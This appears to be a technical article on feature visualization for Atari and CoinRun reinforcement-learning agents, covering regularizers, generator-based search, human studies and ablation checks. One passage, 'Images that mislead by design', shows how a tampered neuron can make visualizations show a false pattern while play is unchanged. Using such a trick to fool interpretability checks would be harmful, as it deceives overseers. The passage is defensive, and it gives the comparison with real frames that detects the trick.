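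The search has no natural stopping point. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation was barely increasing. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 300 steps, which they considered conservative for the networks they tested. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps.

The search finds a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, and a different start could lead to a different one. Erhan and colleagues therefore repeated each search from nine random starts and found that most ended in about the same pattern. Their networks were small, but Nguyen and colleagues also describe in a survey how searches from different noise often give similar results. Even then, the neuron may respond to more than one thing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both human and lion faces, and a search that always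 ends at one of these will miss the other.

### Jitter, total variation and the L1 penalty

Fooling examples produced without regularization are usually full of fine-grained noise. *Feature Visualization* attributes this noise partly to strided convolutions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The Atari network has two strided layers. Such and colleagues used jitter alone for most of their images and added total variation and L1 penalties for some.

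Jitter shifts the image by a random few pixels before each step:

jitter(x; τ)(v, u) = x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁)

Here v is the row and u the column, and the program draws new values of τ₁ and τ₂ at every step from the whole numbers 0 to T − 1. Over many steps, the search therefore raises the average activation over all shifts, which prevents patterns that work in only one alignment with the network's grid. A first-layer filter in the Atari network moves four pixels at a time, so a speckle that lines up with its strongest weights will miss them after a shift of one pixel, while a bright bar several pixels wide will still overlap most of the same weights.

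The shift moves all four frames together, so it preserves motion between them. It preserves exact position less well, which could matter for a neuron that encodes a place on the screen, such as the Rainbow filter that always responded at the same spot.

Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_TV(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1, k) − x(v, u, k))² + (x(v+1, u, k) − x(v, u, k))² ]^(β/2)

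The sum runs over all rows v, columns u and frames k. Mahendran and Vedaldi also divide it by constants that keep its size comparable to that of the other terms. The penalty prevents high-frequency noise, in which each pixel differs sharply from the next. In its preliminary experiments, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that this penalty alone gave fairly good visualizations of an image classifier's neurons.

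The exponent β determines how the penalty treats edges. Suppose the brightness rises from 0 to 1 across a row. If it rises in one jump, the penalty is 1 for both β = 1 and β = 2. If it rises in ten equal steps, the penalty is 10 × 0.1 = 1 for β = 1, but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for β = 2. The larger exponent therefore favours gradual transitions and gives blurrier images. Mahendran and Vedaldi still used β = 2 because β = 1 left isolated spikes.

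Blur is a problem for Atari games, whose objects are often only a few pixels wide and have hard edges. The total variation penalty treats a small ball the same as a speck of noise. But it compares neighbouring pixels only within a frame, so an object that is present in one frame and absent in the next is penalized no more than one that stays. The penalty therefore doesn't suppress blinking, which is a feature of several Seaquest neurons.

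The L1 penalty charges for brightness itself:

R_L1(x) = λ · Σ |xᵢ|

The sum runs over all pixels in all frames, and λ is the penalty per unit of brightness. Such and colleagues used this penalty to push pixels that do not contribute to the objective to zero. Without it, a pixel that does not affect the neuron would keep its starting noise, and a viewer might read meaning into it. The penalty also removes pixels that do contribute, if they contribute less than λ.

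### A filter with four weights

A filter small enough to work out by hand shows these effects. It covers two by two pixels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 in the top row and 0.1 and −0.4 in the bottom row. Each pixel can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The response is

a = 0.5 · x₁ − 0.2 · x₂ + 0.1 · x₃ − 0.4 · x₄

The gradient for each pixel is its weight. The search below starts from uniform grey, to keep the numbers readable, and uses a step size of 0.5.

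| Step | Top left (0.5) | Top right (−0.2) | Bottom left (0.1) | Bottom right (−0.4) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

The search ends with the two positively weighted pixels white and the other two black. The response is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the highest of any permitted image. The image has a bright left column beside a dark right one, so one would call this filter a vertical edge detector.

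Adding an L1 penalty of 0.2 per unit of brightness lowers each pixel's effective weight by 0.2, which gives 0.3, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.6. Only the top left pixel still has a positive effective weight. The bottom left pixel adds 0.1 to the response but 0.2 to the penalty, so the search switches it off, and the response falls to 0.5. The image is now a single bright dot in a corner and no longer looks like a vertical edge, even though the filter hasn't changed and still responds to the bottom left pixel. With a penalty above 0.5, the image would be entirely black.

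A total variation penalty changes the image differently. A weak penalty would only soften the contrast between the columns, while a very strong one would make the whole image evenly grey. The neuron doesn't respond to an evenly grey image at any brightness, because its four weights add up to zero.

The best image also depends on how pixel values are limited. Erhan and colleagues limited the norm of the whole image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixels) rather than each pixel separately. For a first-layer filter, the best image is then proportional to the filter itself. With a norm of 1, its pixels are 0.74, −0.29, 0.15 and −0.59, and the response is 0.68. This image shows all the weights faithfully, but no screen can produce its negative pixel values. Erhan and colleagues also tried restricting pixels to the range of real images for their digit network, but got worse results.

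In deeper layers, the gradient depends on which earlier neurons are active, so it changes at every step and nobody can read the resulting image directly from the weights. The penalty and limit also shape the image in these layers, but a reader can't tell by how much.

### What the Atari images looked like

Such and colleagues used Lucid, a visualization library from Google, to produce images for DQN and Rainbow agents on Seaquest, Pong and Freeway. In each layer they showed the first neurons in the network's numbering rather than picking neurons for their appearance. This makes the sample fairer, but it is small, with three of the 32 filters in the first layer, four of the 64 in the third and three of the 512 fully connected neurons.

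On Seaquest, the first-layer images for both agents looked like edge detectors, matching the edge-like patterns in that layer's weights. This is expected because the best input for a first-layer filter closely follows its weights, so the result mainly confirms that the tool works.

The images for third-layer neurons, also on Seaquest, showed particular styles of object, combinations of objects, and features of animation such as blinking. The image for Rainbow's first neuron contained objects that appear in some of the four frames and not in others. For the same neuron, the patch finder returned moments when the submarine was blinking and about to run out of air. This agreement is informative because the patch finder needs recorded play, while the image is synthesized from the weights alone. From the image alone, a viewer could have learned that the neuron responds to blinking, but could hardly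 have identified the blinking object as a submarine.

The synthesized image for Rainbow's third neuron was harder to interpret. The patch finder showed that this neuron responds most when the submarine nears the surface of the water, but Such and colleagues did not claim to see this in the image.

On Pong, the third-layer images for both agents contained vertical lines and small spots, which resemble the game's paddles and ball. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the neurons detect those objects, because many networks produce lines and spots, and anyone who knows the game will look for paddles. Such and colleagues called the resemblance evocative and said that it needed further work. They reported no patches for these neurons.

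In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. One Rainbow image seemed to show these lanes, out of six images for the fully connected layer (three per agent). This interpretation is plausible because lanes run the full width of the screen, and the fully connected layer is the only hidden layer whose neurons each cover that width. However, it is based on only one neuron.

For the output layer, they returned to Seaquest and maximized the first output neuron of each agent. The Rainbow image had recognizable features, including what looked like the position of the submarine and the seabed. The DQN image had none, and neither maximizing nor minimizing DQN's Q-values produced anything they could interpret. Rupprecht and colleagues also got only fooling examples from their DQN agent.

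### Why Rainbow's first output neuron stands for a low return

Exciting DQN's first output neuron raises a Q-value, but exciting Rainbow's favours the lowest return, because of the way C51 orders its outputs. *Plasticine* (2025), a paper on a software framework for reinforcement learning, sets out the formulas. For each action the network has N outputs, f₁ to f_N, which stand for evenly spaced returns:

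zᵢ = V_min + (i − 1) · Δz, where Δz = (V_max − V_min) / (N − 1)

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The second line is the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Rainbow's 51 returns run from z₁ = −10 up to 10, so the first neuron in the layer corresponds to a return of −10 for the first action.

Suppose all 51 raw outputs are equal. Each return then has a probability of about 2 percent, and the expected return is 0. If f₁ rises by 4 and the others stay the same, the probability of a return of −10 becomes 52 percent and the expected return falls to about −5.1. Exciting this neuron therefore lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value.

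In practice the other 50 outputs also change, since changing any pixel can affect all of them. If all 51 rise by 4, the probabilities stay the same. So raising the first raw output usually raises the probability of a low return, but doesn't guarantee it.

One could maximize the probability itself. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) advises against this for image classifiers, because a class's probability can rise merely because the outputs of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* also found that raw outputs gave better-looking images. Rainbow is different because the probability of a return has a meaning in the game, while a raw output means nothing on its own. Maximizing Rainbow's expected return with the same procedure would give a counterpart to DQN's image. Until someone does this for the same agents, the clear Rainbow image and the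 unclear DQN image could differ because of the objective as much as because of the networks.

The two agents also differ in their training. According to *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), the Rainbow in *Dopamine* is a "lite" version. It leaves out noisy networks (which explore using random weights), double DQN (which reduces overestimation of values) and the dueling architecture (the two-stream design that Ape-X also has). It keeps Rainbow's changes to replay and the training target, either of which might affect what the network represents.

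Another problem with the DQN image is that it probably raises every Q-value, because a position that is good for one action is usually good for most others. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same effect in an image classifier, where an image optimized for one antelope species also strongly activates the neuron for a similar one. They recommend an objective that raises the chosen neuron's activation relative to the others in its layer. For a Q-network, this would mean maximizing the gap between one action's value and the rest.

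### How far these images can be trusted

The published images cover only two of the Zoo's seven algorithms, both value-based. Such and colleagues note that the procedure would work for any agent in the Zoo, but they did not run it for A2C, IMPALA, Ape-X, ES or GA in that paper. The images therefore cannot support a general comparison between gradient training and evolution. There are also only about 30 of them, from three games.

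Each image comes from a run that they describe as representative, but they do not explain how they chose it or show the same neurons for other runs. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so the first neuron in one run does not correspond to the first neuron in another. Comparing runs would require matching neurons by what they respond to.

For the third-layer Seaquest images, Such and colleagues tuned the regularization by hand until the images improved, as is common practice. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tried random settings for a related method and kept those that gave the best-looking images, but they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. A person who tunes for recognizable images is therefore selecting for something other than the neuron's response,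 and in Atari this person already knows to expect submarines and paddles. Fixing the settings beforehand and using them for every neuron would remove much of this bias, though some of the images would be ugly.

### From small digit networks to generators

The idea of looking for inputs that excite a neuron comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at a particular angle. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks by optimizing an input pattern to excite a chosen neuron. They used small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. When they fed each optimized pattern to the other neurons in the layer, they found that most patterns strongly excited only the neuron they were made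 for.

Applying the method to larger networks produced noisy images. By 2013 researchers were using it on the output neurons of image classifiers, and in 2015 several groups improved the images. Mahendran and Vedaldi added total variation, and researchers at Google added jitter. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularizers in a tool that could visualize neurons in every layer. The Atari images by Such and colleagues use this generation of methods.

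In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues stopped optimizing pixels. They took a generator, a network trained to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic photograph, and connected its output to the classifier they wanted to study. The search changes only the list, which they call the code:

y* = the y that maximizes a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image that the generator makes from the code y, ‖y‖ is the norm of the code, and λ is 0.005. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the neuron through the image to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The method also keeps each number in the code within the range it takes for real photographs. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so the images contain coherent objects instead of scattered fragments.

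The generator worked nearly as well for a network of the same design trained to recognize scenes, but worse as the design of the network under study became more different. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the generator was copying its training images and found no sign of that. *Feature Visualization* points out that when the generator supplies so much of the picture, a viewer may not know what came from the generator and what came from the network under study. Such and colleagues suggested a generative model of Atari frames as a next step for their own images. Rupprecht and colleagues use a model of this kind, but to search for whole situations rather than for what single neurons detect.

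### Tools in 2026

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced Lucid, along with notebooks that run in a web browser. The Zoo's code includes wrappers that load its agents into Lucid. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Lucid's repository was last changed in February 2023 and is now archived. Lucid doesn't support TensorFlow 2, so reproducing Such and colleagues' images exactly requires an old version of TensorFlow and working downloads of the agents.

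Lucent adapts Lucid to PyTorch, a more widely used framework. Its GitHub page, *Lucent*, describes it as pre-alpha software and gives a one-line installation command. Its Libraries.io entry, *torch lucent*, lists notebooks that recreate some of Lucid's. Lucent suits agents already built in PyTorch, such as those from Stable-Baselines3, whose A2C and PPO agents would extend the work to algorithms not covered by Such and colleagues' images. The Zoo's own agents would first need to be converted to PyTorch.

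A researcher can also implement the method without either library, using any framework that computes gradients. The version by Zhu and Cangelosi is a good template because its main loop has only a few lines. It stores the image as a set of waves of different frequencies (the Fourier representation) instead of as pixels. At each step it converts the waves into an image, randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image, computes the gradient of the chosen neuron's output and updates the waves. Zhu and Cangelosi used it on three convolutional image classifiers and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images from the transformer were more diffuse.

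Zhu and Cangelosi describe the Fourier representation as a way of suppressing noise. *Feature Visualization* argues more cautiously, and convincingly, that the representation doesn't rule out any images, because any picture made of pixels can also be made of waves. It makes the search move more readily through smooth images, which changes the local maximum that the search reaches. The search can still reach noisy images, so jitter or a penalty remains necessary.

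The standard recipes also assume colour photographs, so they need a few changes for Atari observations. *Feature Visualization* adjusts for the way red, green and blue vary together in photographs. The program should leave this adjustment out, because the four channels of an observation are frames from different times and the adjustment would distort them. Scaling and rotation are also riskier than they are for photographs, since every frame the agent saw in training had the same size and orientation. A jitter of one to three pixels, the same for all four frames, is a safer starting point because it breaks the alignment with the first layer's grid and moves each object only slightly.

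## Testing whether a synthesized input shows what the neuron detects

Two teams tried activation maximization on Atari agents at about the same time, in experiments that had little in common, and drew opposite conclusions. Such and colleagues got some images with recognizable features and expected a more systematic search to find more. Rupprecht and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attempt on reinforcement learning agents, concluded that the common techniques do not work directly on these agents.

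| | Such and colleagues | Rupprecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | DQN and Rainbow, final models from *Dopamine* | Double DQN, trained for two million steps |
| Neurons | Convolutional, fully connected and output | Apparently only outputs |
| Meaning of the output | Q-value (DQN), probability of one return (Rainbow) | Q-value |
| Regularization | Jitter, sometimes total variation and L1 | Smoothed gradients, total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling, cropping |
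| Standard for success | Recognizable features | Resemblance to a real game state |

Both teams tried to excite the outputs of a DQN agent, and neither got an image that a person could interpret. Rupprecht's agent had trained for only about 8 million frames, if each step covered the usual four, while the Zoo's A2C agents played 400 million. But *Dopamine*'s final DQN model also produced uninterpretable images, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

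Rupprecht and colleagues' conclusion is broader than their evidence. They show the failure for one DQN agent and show no directly optimized images for hidden layers or for policy-gradient agents. Such and colleagues succeeded mostly with hidden layers, and with one Rainbow output.

Both teams looked at the images and described them instead of measuring readability, and they were looking for different things. A viewer hoping to recognize a paddle and a ball would call an image of vertical lines and small spots a partial success, but a viewer expecting a screen from Pong would call it a fooling example.

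### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. It generates its levels at random, so an agent cannot memorize them. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the game with PPO for about 2 billion steps, until the network failed about one level in 200. When they synthesized inputs for its neurons, they got featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first. The same method works well on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

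They then changed the method in several ways:

- They made the jitter larger and smaller. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because the game never rotates or rescales its screen.
- The clouds tended towards extreme colours, so they penalized strong first-layer activations. This shrank the extreme areas but didn't make the images any clearer.
- They changed the objective, for example to match the activations of a reference image, or to excite a combination of neurons instead of one.
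- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated object graphics, added noise to its images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

None of this noticeably improved the images.

Real examples worked much better. The researchers recorded a few thousand observations from the agent's play and computed one layer's activations for each. To find groups of channels that tend to be active together, they used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few patterns without negative numbers. For each group, they displayed the patches of the observations that activated it most. Many patches showed a single kind of object, such as a coin, a buzzsaw or the left end of a platform.

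This method can also miss part of what a group of neurons detects. The game shows the agent's speed in the top left corner of each observation, and the group that responded to coins also responded to a white square there, which means full speed to the right. A small set of top patches could easily have missed the square. The researchers found it by searching, for each screen position, for the observation that activated the group most there.

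### Why the search might fail

Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that their fooling examples may arise because the features the network learned are not complex enough to rebuild a meaningful image, or because a search starting from random noise is too unconstrained. Agents may also spread a feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron has a recognizable preferred input. Researchers could test each of these explanations.

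| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The game makes few visual demands | A few pixels cut from a real frame excite the neuron almost as much as the whole object |
| The search is under-constrained | The synthesized input excites the neuron more than any recorded frame, and restricting the search to plausible frames gives readable images |
| Features are spread over many neurons | Combinations of neurons give readable images where single neurons do not, and removing one neuron barely changes the score |

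The CoinRun researchers combined the first two explanations. They think the agent could solve the game by picking out small configurations of pixels, and that these shortcuts work on game screens but behave unpredictably on the far larger set of images the search can reach. Their real examples support this by showing that the network distinguishes objects on the screens it was trained on. Varying the graphics did not produce readable images, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, though perhaps the agent could still solve the altered game with shortcuts.

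Spreading does not explain the clouds in the CoinRun network, where most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel and exciting a group did not give better images than exciting a neuron. It may still matter for the Zoo's evolved agents, whose activations looked more distributed, but nobody has published synthesized images for them.

Rupprecht and colleagues restricted the search with a generator trained on game frames and got recognizable screens from the same kind of agent, at least for whole situations. This is limited support for the second explanation, because such a generator would produce recognizable screens for almost any objective, including one based on a network with random weights. A better test would compare how strongly each image excites the output. If the fooling example reaches a much higher Q-value than any recorded frame, the search has found an input for which training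 never required a sensible output.

The CoinRun researchers also proposed a broader explanation, the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features arise only if the training data vary enough at the level of detail in question. To test it, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and had two researchers judge how many of each agent's features made sense, using real examples. Averaged over two agents and both judges, the share rose from 20 percent with 100 levels to 84 percent with 100,000. But the judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5 percent of the features and the other 8.75 percent, so a single person's judgment of interpretability is weak evidence.

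Most Atari games show the same few backgrounds and objects, so if the hypothesis is right, their agents will often be hard to interpret. The submarine neuron in the Ape-X agent is an exception, since the real image patches that activated it most strongly made sense.

### Do the images help people predict a neuron's response?

The main experiments on this question used image classifiers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people could predict the responses of filters in Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw either synthesized images for a filter or the photographs that excited it most, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, one of the new photographs produced a very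 high response and the other a very low one.

Participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthesized references, where guessing would give 50 percent. With photographs they chose correctly in 92 percent, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. This main experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. When participants saw one reference image instead of nine, they scored 65 percent with a synthesized image and 73 percent with a photograph.

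The second experiment also compared people who knew convolutional networks with people who didn't, and found no significant difference. Borowski and colleagues tested the common complaint that published images are hand-picked. Participants did slightly, but not significantly, better on filters chosen for their clear images than on random ones. They did better with photographs than with synthesized images on both sets of filters.

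One could object that this test favours photographs, since the new images were also photographs. The usual argument for synthesis, which Zhu and Cangelosi repeat, is that it separates the cause of a neuron's response from features that merely accompany it, as in the example of the bird and the branch.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how hiding part of a picture would change a filter's response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited the filter and covered a different 90 by 90 pixel square in each, using the average colour of the hidden pixels. One square lowered the response as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the filter more. The 323 online participants and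 two of the researchers completed more than 12,000 trials.

| Reference images shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 percent |
| Synthesized | about 67 percent |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66 to 67 percent |

People guess correctly more than 50 percent of the time even without reference images, perhaps because they assume that a square covering the main object lowers the neuron's response more. Synthesized images and photographs each raise accuracy by about seven points. The synthesized images therefore give some information about what causes a response, but this experiment provides no evidence that they give more than photographs do. Photographs were better in the earlier experiment, so their advantage depends on what one wants to predict.

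These results may not transfer to Atari agents. They come from a network for which synthesis produces clear images, so images synthesized for an Atari agent would probably help people less. But real frames may also be less informative than photographs, because the same objects keep appearing together in a game. In Seaquest, the submarine at the surface always appears with the same sky and waterline, so neurons that respond to different ones of these three would have similar top frames.

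#### What an unreadable image can mean

The experiments measure whether an image helps a person, not whether it accurately shows what excites the neuron. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that networks can use fine textures and other patterns that people don't recognize. A noisy image may therefore be accurate, and regularizing it into something recognizable may make it less accurate. An unreadable image is of little use to a person, but it doesn't prove that the method failed.

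Even a faithful image of the maximum leaves out most of what a neuron does. Borowski and colleagues note that it can miss features that raise the neuron's activation to, say, 70 percent of its maximum, and Zimmermann and colleagues add that a function's extreme points do not describe the whole function. This matters in games because a neuron may be only moderately active for most of an episode. If the input that produces the maximum is far from any screen the game can show, the image represents a response that never occurs in play.

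#### Images that mislead by design

Someone who controls a network's weights can make a neuron's synthesized input show almost anything without changing how the agent plays. Suppose a neuron computes f on game frames, with values from 0 to 5, and the attacker wants its image to show the pattern that excites some other function h, with values from 0 to 8. The attacker adds a detector n that outputs 0 for game frames and 1 for anything else, and builds

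a(x) = max(0, f(x) − 10·n(x)) + max(0, h(x) − 10·(1 − n(x)))

On a game frame, n is 0, so the second term vanishes and the neuron outputs f as before. On noise, n is 1, so the first term vanishes and the neuron outputs h. A search that starts from noise therefore climbs towards the highest value of h and produces an image unrelated to what the neuron does in the game. The detector should be easy to build for Atari, because game screens have large flat areas and random noise has none.

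Ordinary training can accidentally cause a weaker version of the same problem, even though few people have a reason to tamper with a Seaquest agent. Training adjusts a neuron's response to game frames but leaves its response to noise largely unconstrained. Comparing the synthesized image with real frames would reveal the problem whether it was deliberate or accidental.

### Comparing with the strongest real frames

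The first check on a synthesized input is whether it shares a feature with the recorded frames that excite the same neuron most. The second is whether the neuron responds to both with similar strength. If its activation reaches 3 on the best real patch and 40 on the synthesized input, the synthesized input has pushed the neuron outside its normal range.

How one collects the frames also matters. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, warn against judging a neuron by a single strongest example. In one image classifier, the output for "Siberian husky" responded most strongly to a picture from a different class, a dog sled with several dogs. They propose dividing the data into blocks and taking the strongest example from each:

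sₜ = the x in block Dₜ that maximizes f(x)

Taking one example from each block of a recording suits games well, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the top nine of a whole recording could all come from one second of play. The Zoo's recordings have 2,500 steps each, so ten blocks of 250 steps give ten examples, each from a different stretch of about 17 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues add that the top nine images may show only one of several kinds of feature that a neuron prefers, and using blocks also helps with this.

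Even with real frames, it can be unclear which of several objects that appear together a neuron detects. Editing the frames can reduce this problem. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to find text labels for neurons in image networks, tests labels this way. After an editing program removed the volcano from a picture, the activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" fell to nearly zero, and the same happened with a steam train. *LINE* also reports that the editing sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artifacts, in which case it is unclear whether the label or the edit is at fault.

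Atari frames are easier to edit than photographs. One can remove the submarine by painting over it with the colour of the surrounding water in all four frames of the observation. If the neuron's response hardly changes, the neuron was not detecting the submarine, whatever the synthesized image looked like. As a control, one should also paint over a fish of the same size.

### Repeating from several random starts

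The search finds a local maximum, so a researcher should repeat it from perhaps ten different starting inputs with identical settings. If every run gives a similar pattern and a similar activation, the result at least doesn't depend on the initial noise. If the activations are similar but the patterns differ, the neuron probably responds to several patterns. If the activations vary widely, the search is getting stuck, and its images may reveal little about what the neuron detects.

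It is better to compare the images by feeding them all to the network and measuring the average activation of every filter in the layer than to compare them pixel by pixel. When the objective is the average activation of a whole filter, the same pattern can appear anywhere on the screen, so two images of it may share hardly any pixels.

Searches from different starting points can produce the same image even if it is meaningless. With the altered neuron in the example above, every search could end at the same false pattern.

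### Running the same procedure on an untrained network

An image that looks like a Pong paddle is evidence of learning only if an untrained network doesn't produce the same image. Even without training, a convolutional filter repeats one pattern across the screen and a regularizer favours smooth shapes. Rupprecht and colleagues cite work that uses networks with random weights to regularize images.

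This check is easy for five of the Zoo's algorithms because the Zoo stores their networks from before training. For DQN and Rainbow, one has to create a new network with random weights. Either way, the untrained network must get the same regularization as the trained one. Tuning the regularization by hand for the trained network alone, as Such and colleagues did for their third-layer Seaquest images, would unfairly favor that network.

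The comparison should also be blind. Such and colleagues showed eight third-layer images for Pong, four from each agent. One could mix them with eight from untrained networks and ask a person who knows Pong to pick out the eight from trained agents. Someone guessing would get at least seven right only about once in 200 attempts, so a person who does that well is probably seeing something that training produced. A guesser would get six right about one time in sixteen, which is too often to settle the question.

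If images from the trained and untrained networks look alike, they provide no evidence of learning, but the neuron may still be useful. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained only the later layers of Pong agents and left the convolutional layers at their random initial weights. Some of these agents played at expert level, so random filters can supply all the visual information that good Pong play requires.

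### Removing the neuron and measuring the score

The three checks above test the image, not whether the agent uses the neuron. To test that, researchers usually switch the neuron off and let the agent play.

In one of Norton's agents, only three of the 64 neurons in the first fully connected layer (numbers 42, 47 and 54) were active after 200 million training steps. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average output was above 0.01. The agent scored 19.4 at Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, but 7.4 after Norton switched off neuron 54.

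This is strong evidence that the agent depends on neuron 54, but it comes from only one agent, and Norton gives no error range for the two scores. He also lists the agent's maximum reward as 19.2, slightly below the 19.4, but the difference is negligible compared with a drop of 12 points.

Neuron 54's role is less certain. Norton measured how well each neuron's output separates the actions up, down and stay, using the Fisher ratio, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them.

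| Neuron | Fisher ratio | Correlation with the estimated state value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Neuron 54 hardly distinguishes between actions, but its output rises and falls with the agent's estimate of the state value. Norton concludes that it encodes value, and that removing it lowers the score so much because the policy and the value estimate share the same three neurons. This explanation seems incomplete, because PPO uses the value estimate only during training. The policy output alone chooses actions during play, so losing the value estimate would not by itself lower the score. The drop implies that neuron 54 also affects the choice of action, perhaps only in combination with the other two.

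Another possible cause is how the neuron was removed. Setting its output to zero deletes both the information it carries and its average contribution to the next layer, which may depend on that constant amount. Fixing the output at its average removes only the information. If the score then stays near 19, the agent needed the constant amount, not the information.

#### Active neurons that do nothing

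A neuron's activity alone is poor evidence that the agent uses it, as Norton's Freeway agents show. An agent can earn about 65 percent of the best possible score by holding the joystick up in every frame, without looking at the screen. One agent had four active neurons and scored 22.0, and it still scored 21.9 with all four removed. Another had five active neurons, and removing them cut its score from 20.8 to zero. Synthesized inputs for the first agent's neurons might have looked as convincing as those for the second's, but they would have explained nothing about its play.

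In a network trained in the ordinary way, removing one neuron will often have little effect for a different reason. When Norton trained the convolutional layers as well, Pong agents used 58 to 64 of the 64 neurons, and several neurons probably carried similar information. He also removed all active neurons at once, and every Pong agent's score fell to −21. For the ordinary agents this amounts to removing the whole layer, so we learn little from it about any particular neuron. A study of a standard Atari agent should therefore remove groups of similar neurons as well as single ones.

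#### Predicting which mistakes will follow

A lower score shows that a neuron matters, but not that it detects what its image seems to show. A more demanding test predicts the kind of mistake that removal should cause. The CoinRun researchers did this for the group of channels that responded to buzzsaws. They represented the group as a vector v of channel weights and multiplied the next layer's weights by

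P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This deletes the part of the activity that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If v consists of a single channel, the result is the same as switching that channel off.

The original and altered agents each played 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures caused by enemies or anything else did not measurably change. The same edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent, and failures caused by enemies moving right from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. Some of the enemies moving right had probably been moving left earlier, since enemies can turn around.

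When the researchers left the agent unaltered and made the buzzsaws invisible, it failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. The edited agent failed less often, so it must still have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

One could run the same kind of test on the submarine neuron in the Zoo's Ape-X agent. If the agent uses this neuron to locate the submarine, fixing all 49 units of its filter at their averages should lead to more collisions and worse aim. It should also change the score more than doing the same to other third-layer filters with similar average activity. Sticky actions would guard against a memorized routine, and running at least 100 episodes per condition would reduce the effect of chance. If the score and collisions don't change, the filter's activity may still track the submarine, but the agent gets the position from somewhere else.

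## Training a generator of game frames and searching it for extreme states

Rupprecht and colleagues search the latent space of a generator for situations in which the agent expects to do very well or very badly. They use a generator because changing pixels directly had given them only fooling examples. Removing a neuron shows how much the agent depends on it, but doesn't identify these situations. The search can find only frames the generator can produce, so anyone rebuilding the method should take as much care with the generator as with the search.

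### Encoding and rebuilding a frame

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a frame s into 100 means μ and 100 standard deviations σ, which describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the latent space. The decoder g turns a point from that distribution back into a frame ŝ. To pick the point, the program draws 100 random numbers z from a standard Gaussian and computes

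c = μ + σ · z, and then ŝ = g(c)

Because z is random, the decoder has to rebuild the same frame from many slightly different points, so neighbouring points tend to produce similar frames. Without this similarity, each small step of a search could land on an unrelated screen.

### The three losses

Training lowers a sum of three terms:

L = L_p + η · L_a + λ · L_KL

The first term, L_p, compares the rebuilt frame with the original. An ordinary VAE gives every pixel the same importance, which works badly for Atari games. A ball that covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame contributes about 0.06 percent of the pixels, so a generator that leaves it out loses almost nothing. Rupprecht and colleagues instead weight each pixel by its influence on the agent:

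L_p = Σᵢ wᵢ · (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)², where wᵢ = |∂π/∂sᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π/∂sⱼ|

Here i and j run over the pixels, and ∂π/∂sᵢ is the change in the agent's output when pixel i changes slightly. Guided backpropagation computes this gradient, discarding negative signals on the way back through the network. If a fifth of the total gradient falls evenly on the four ball pixels, each has a weight of 0.05, about 350 times its weight if all pixels counted equally, so the generator can no longer leave out the ball.

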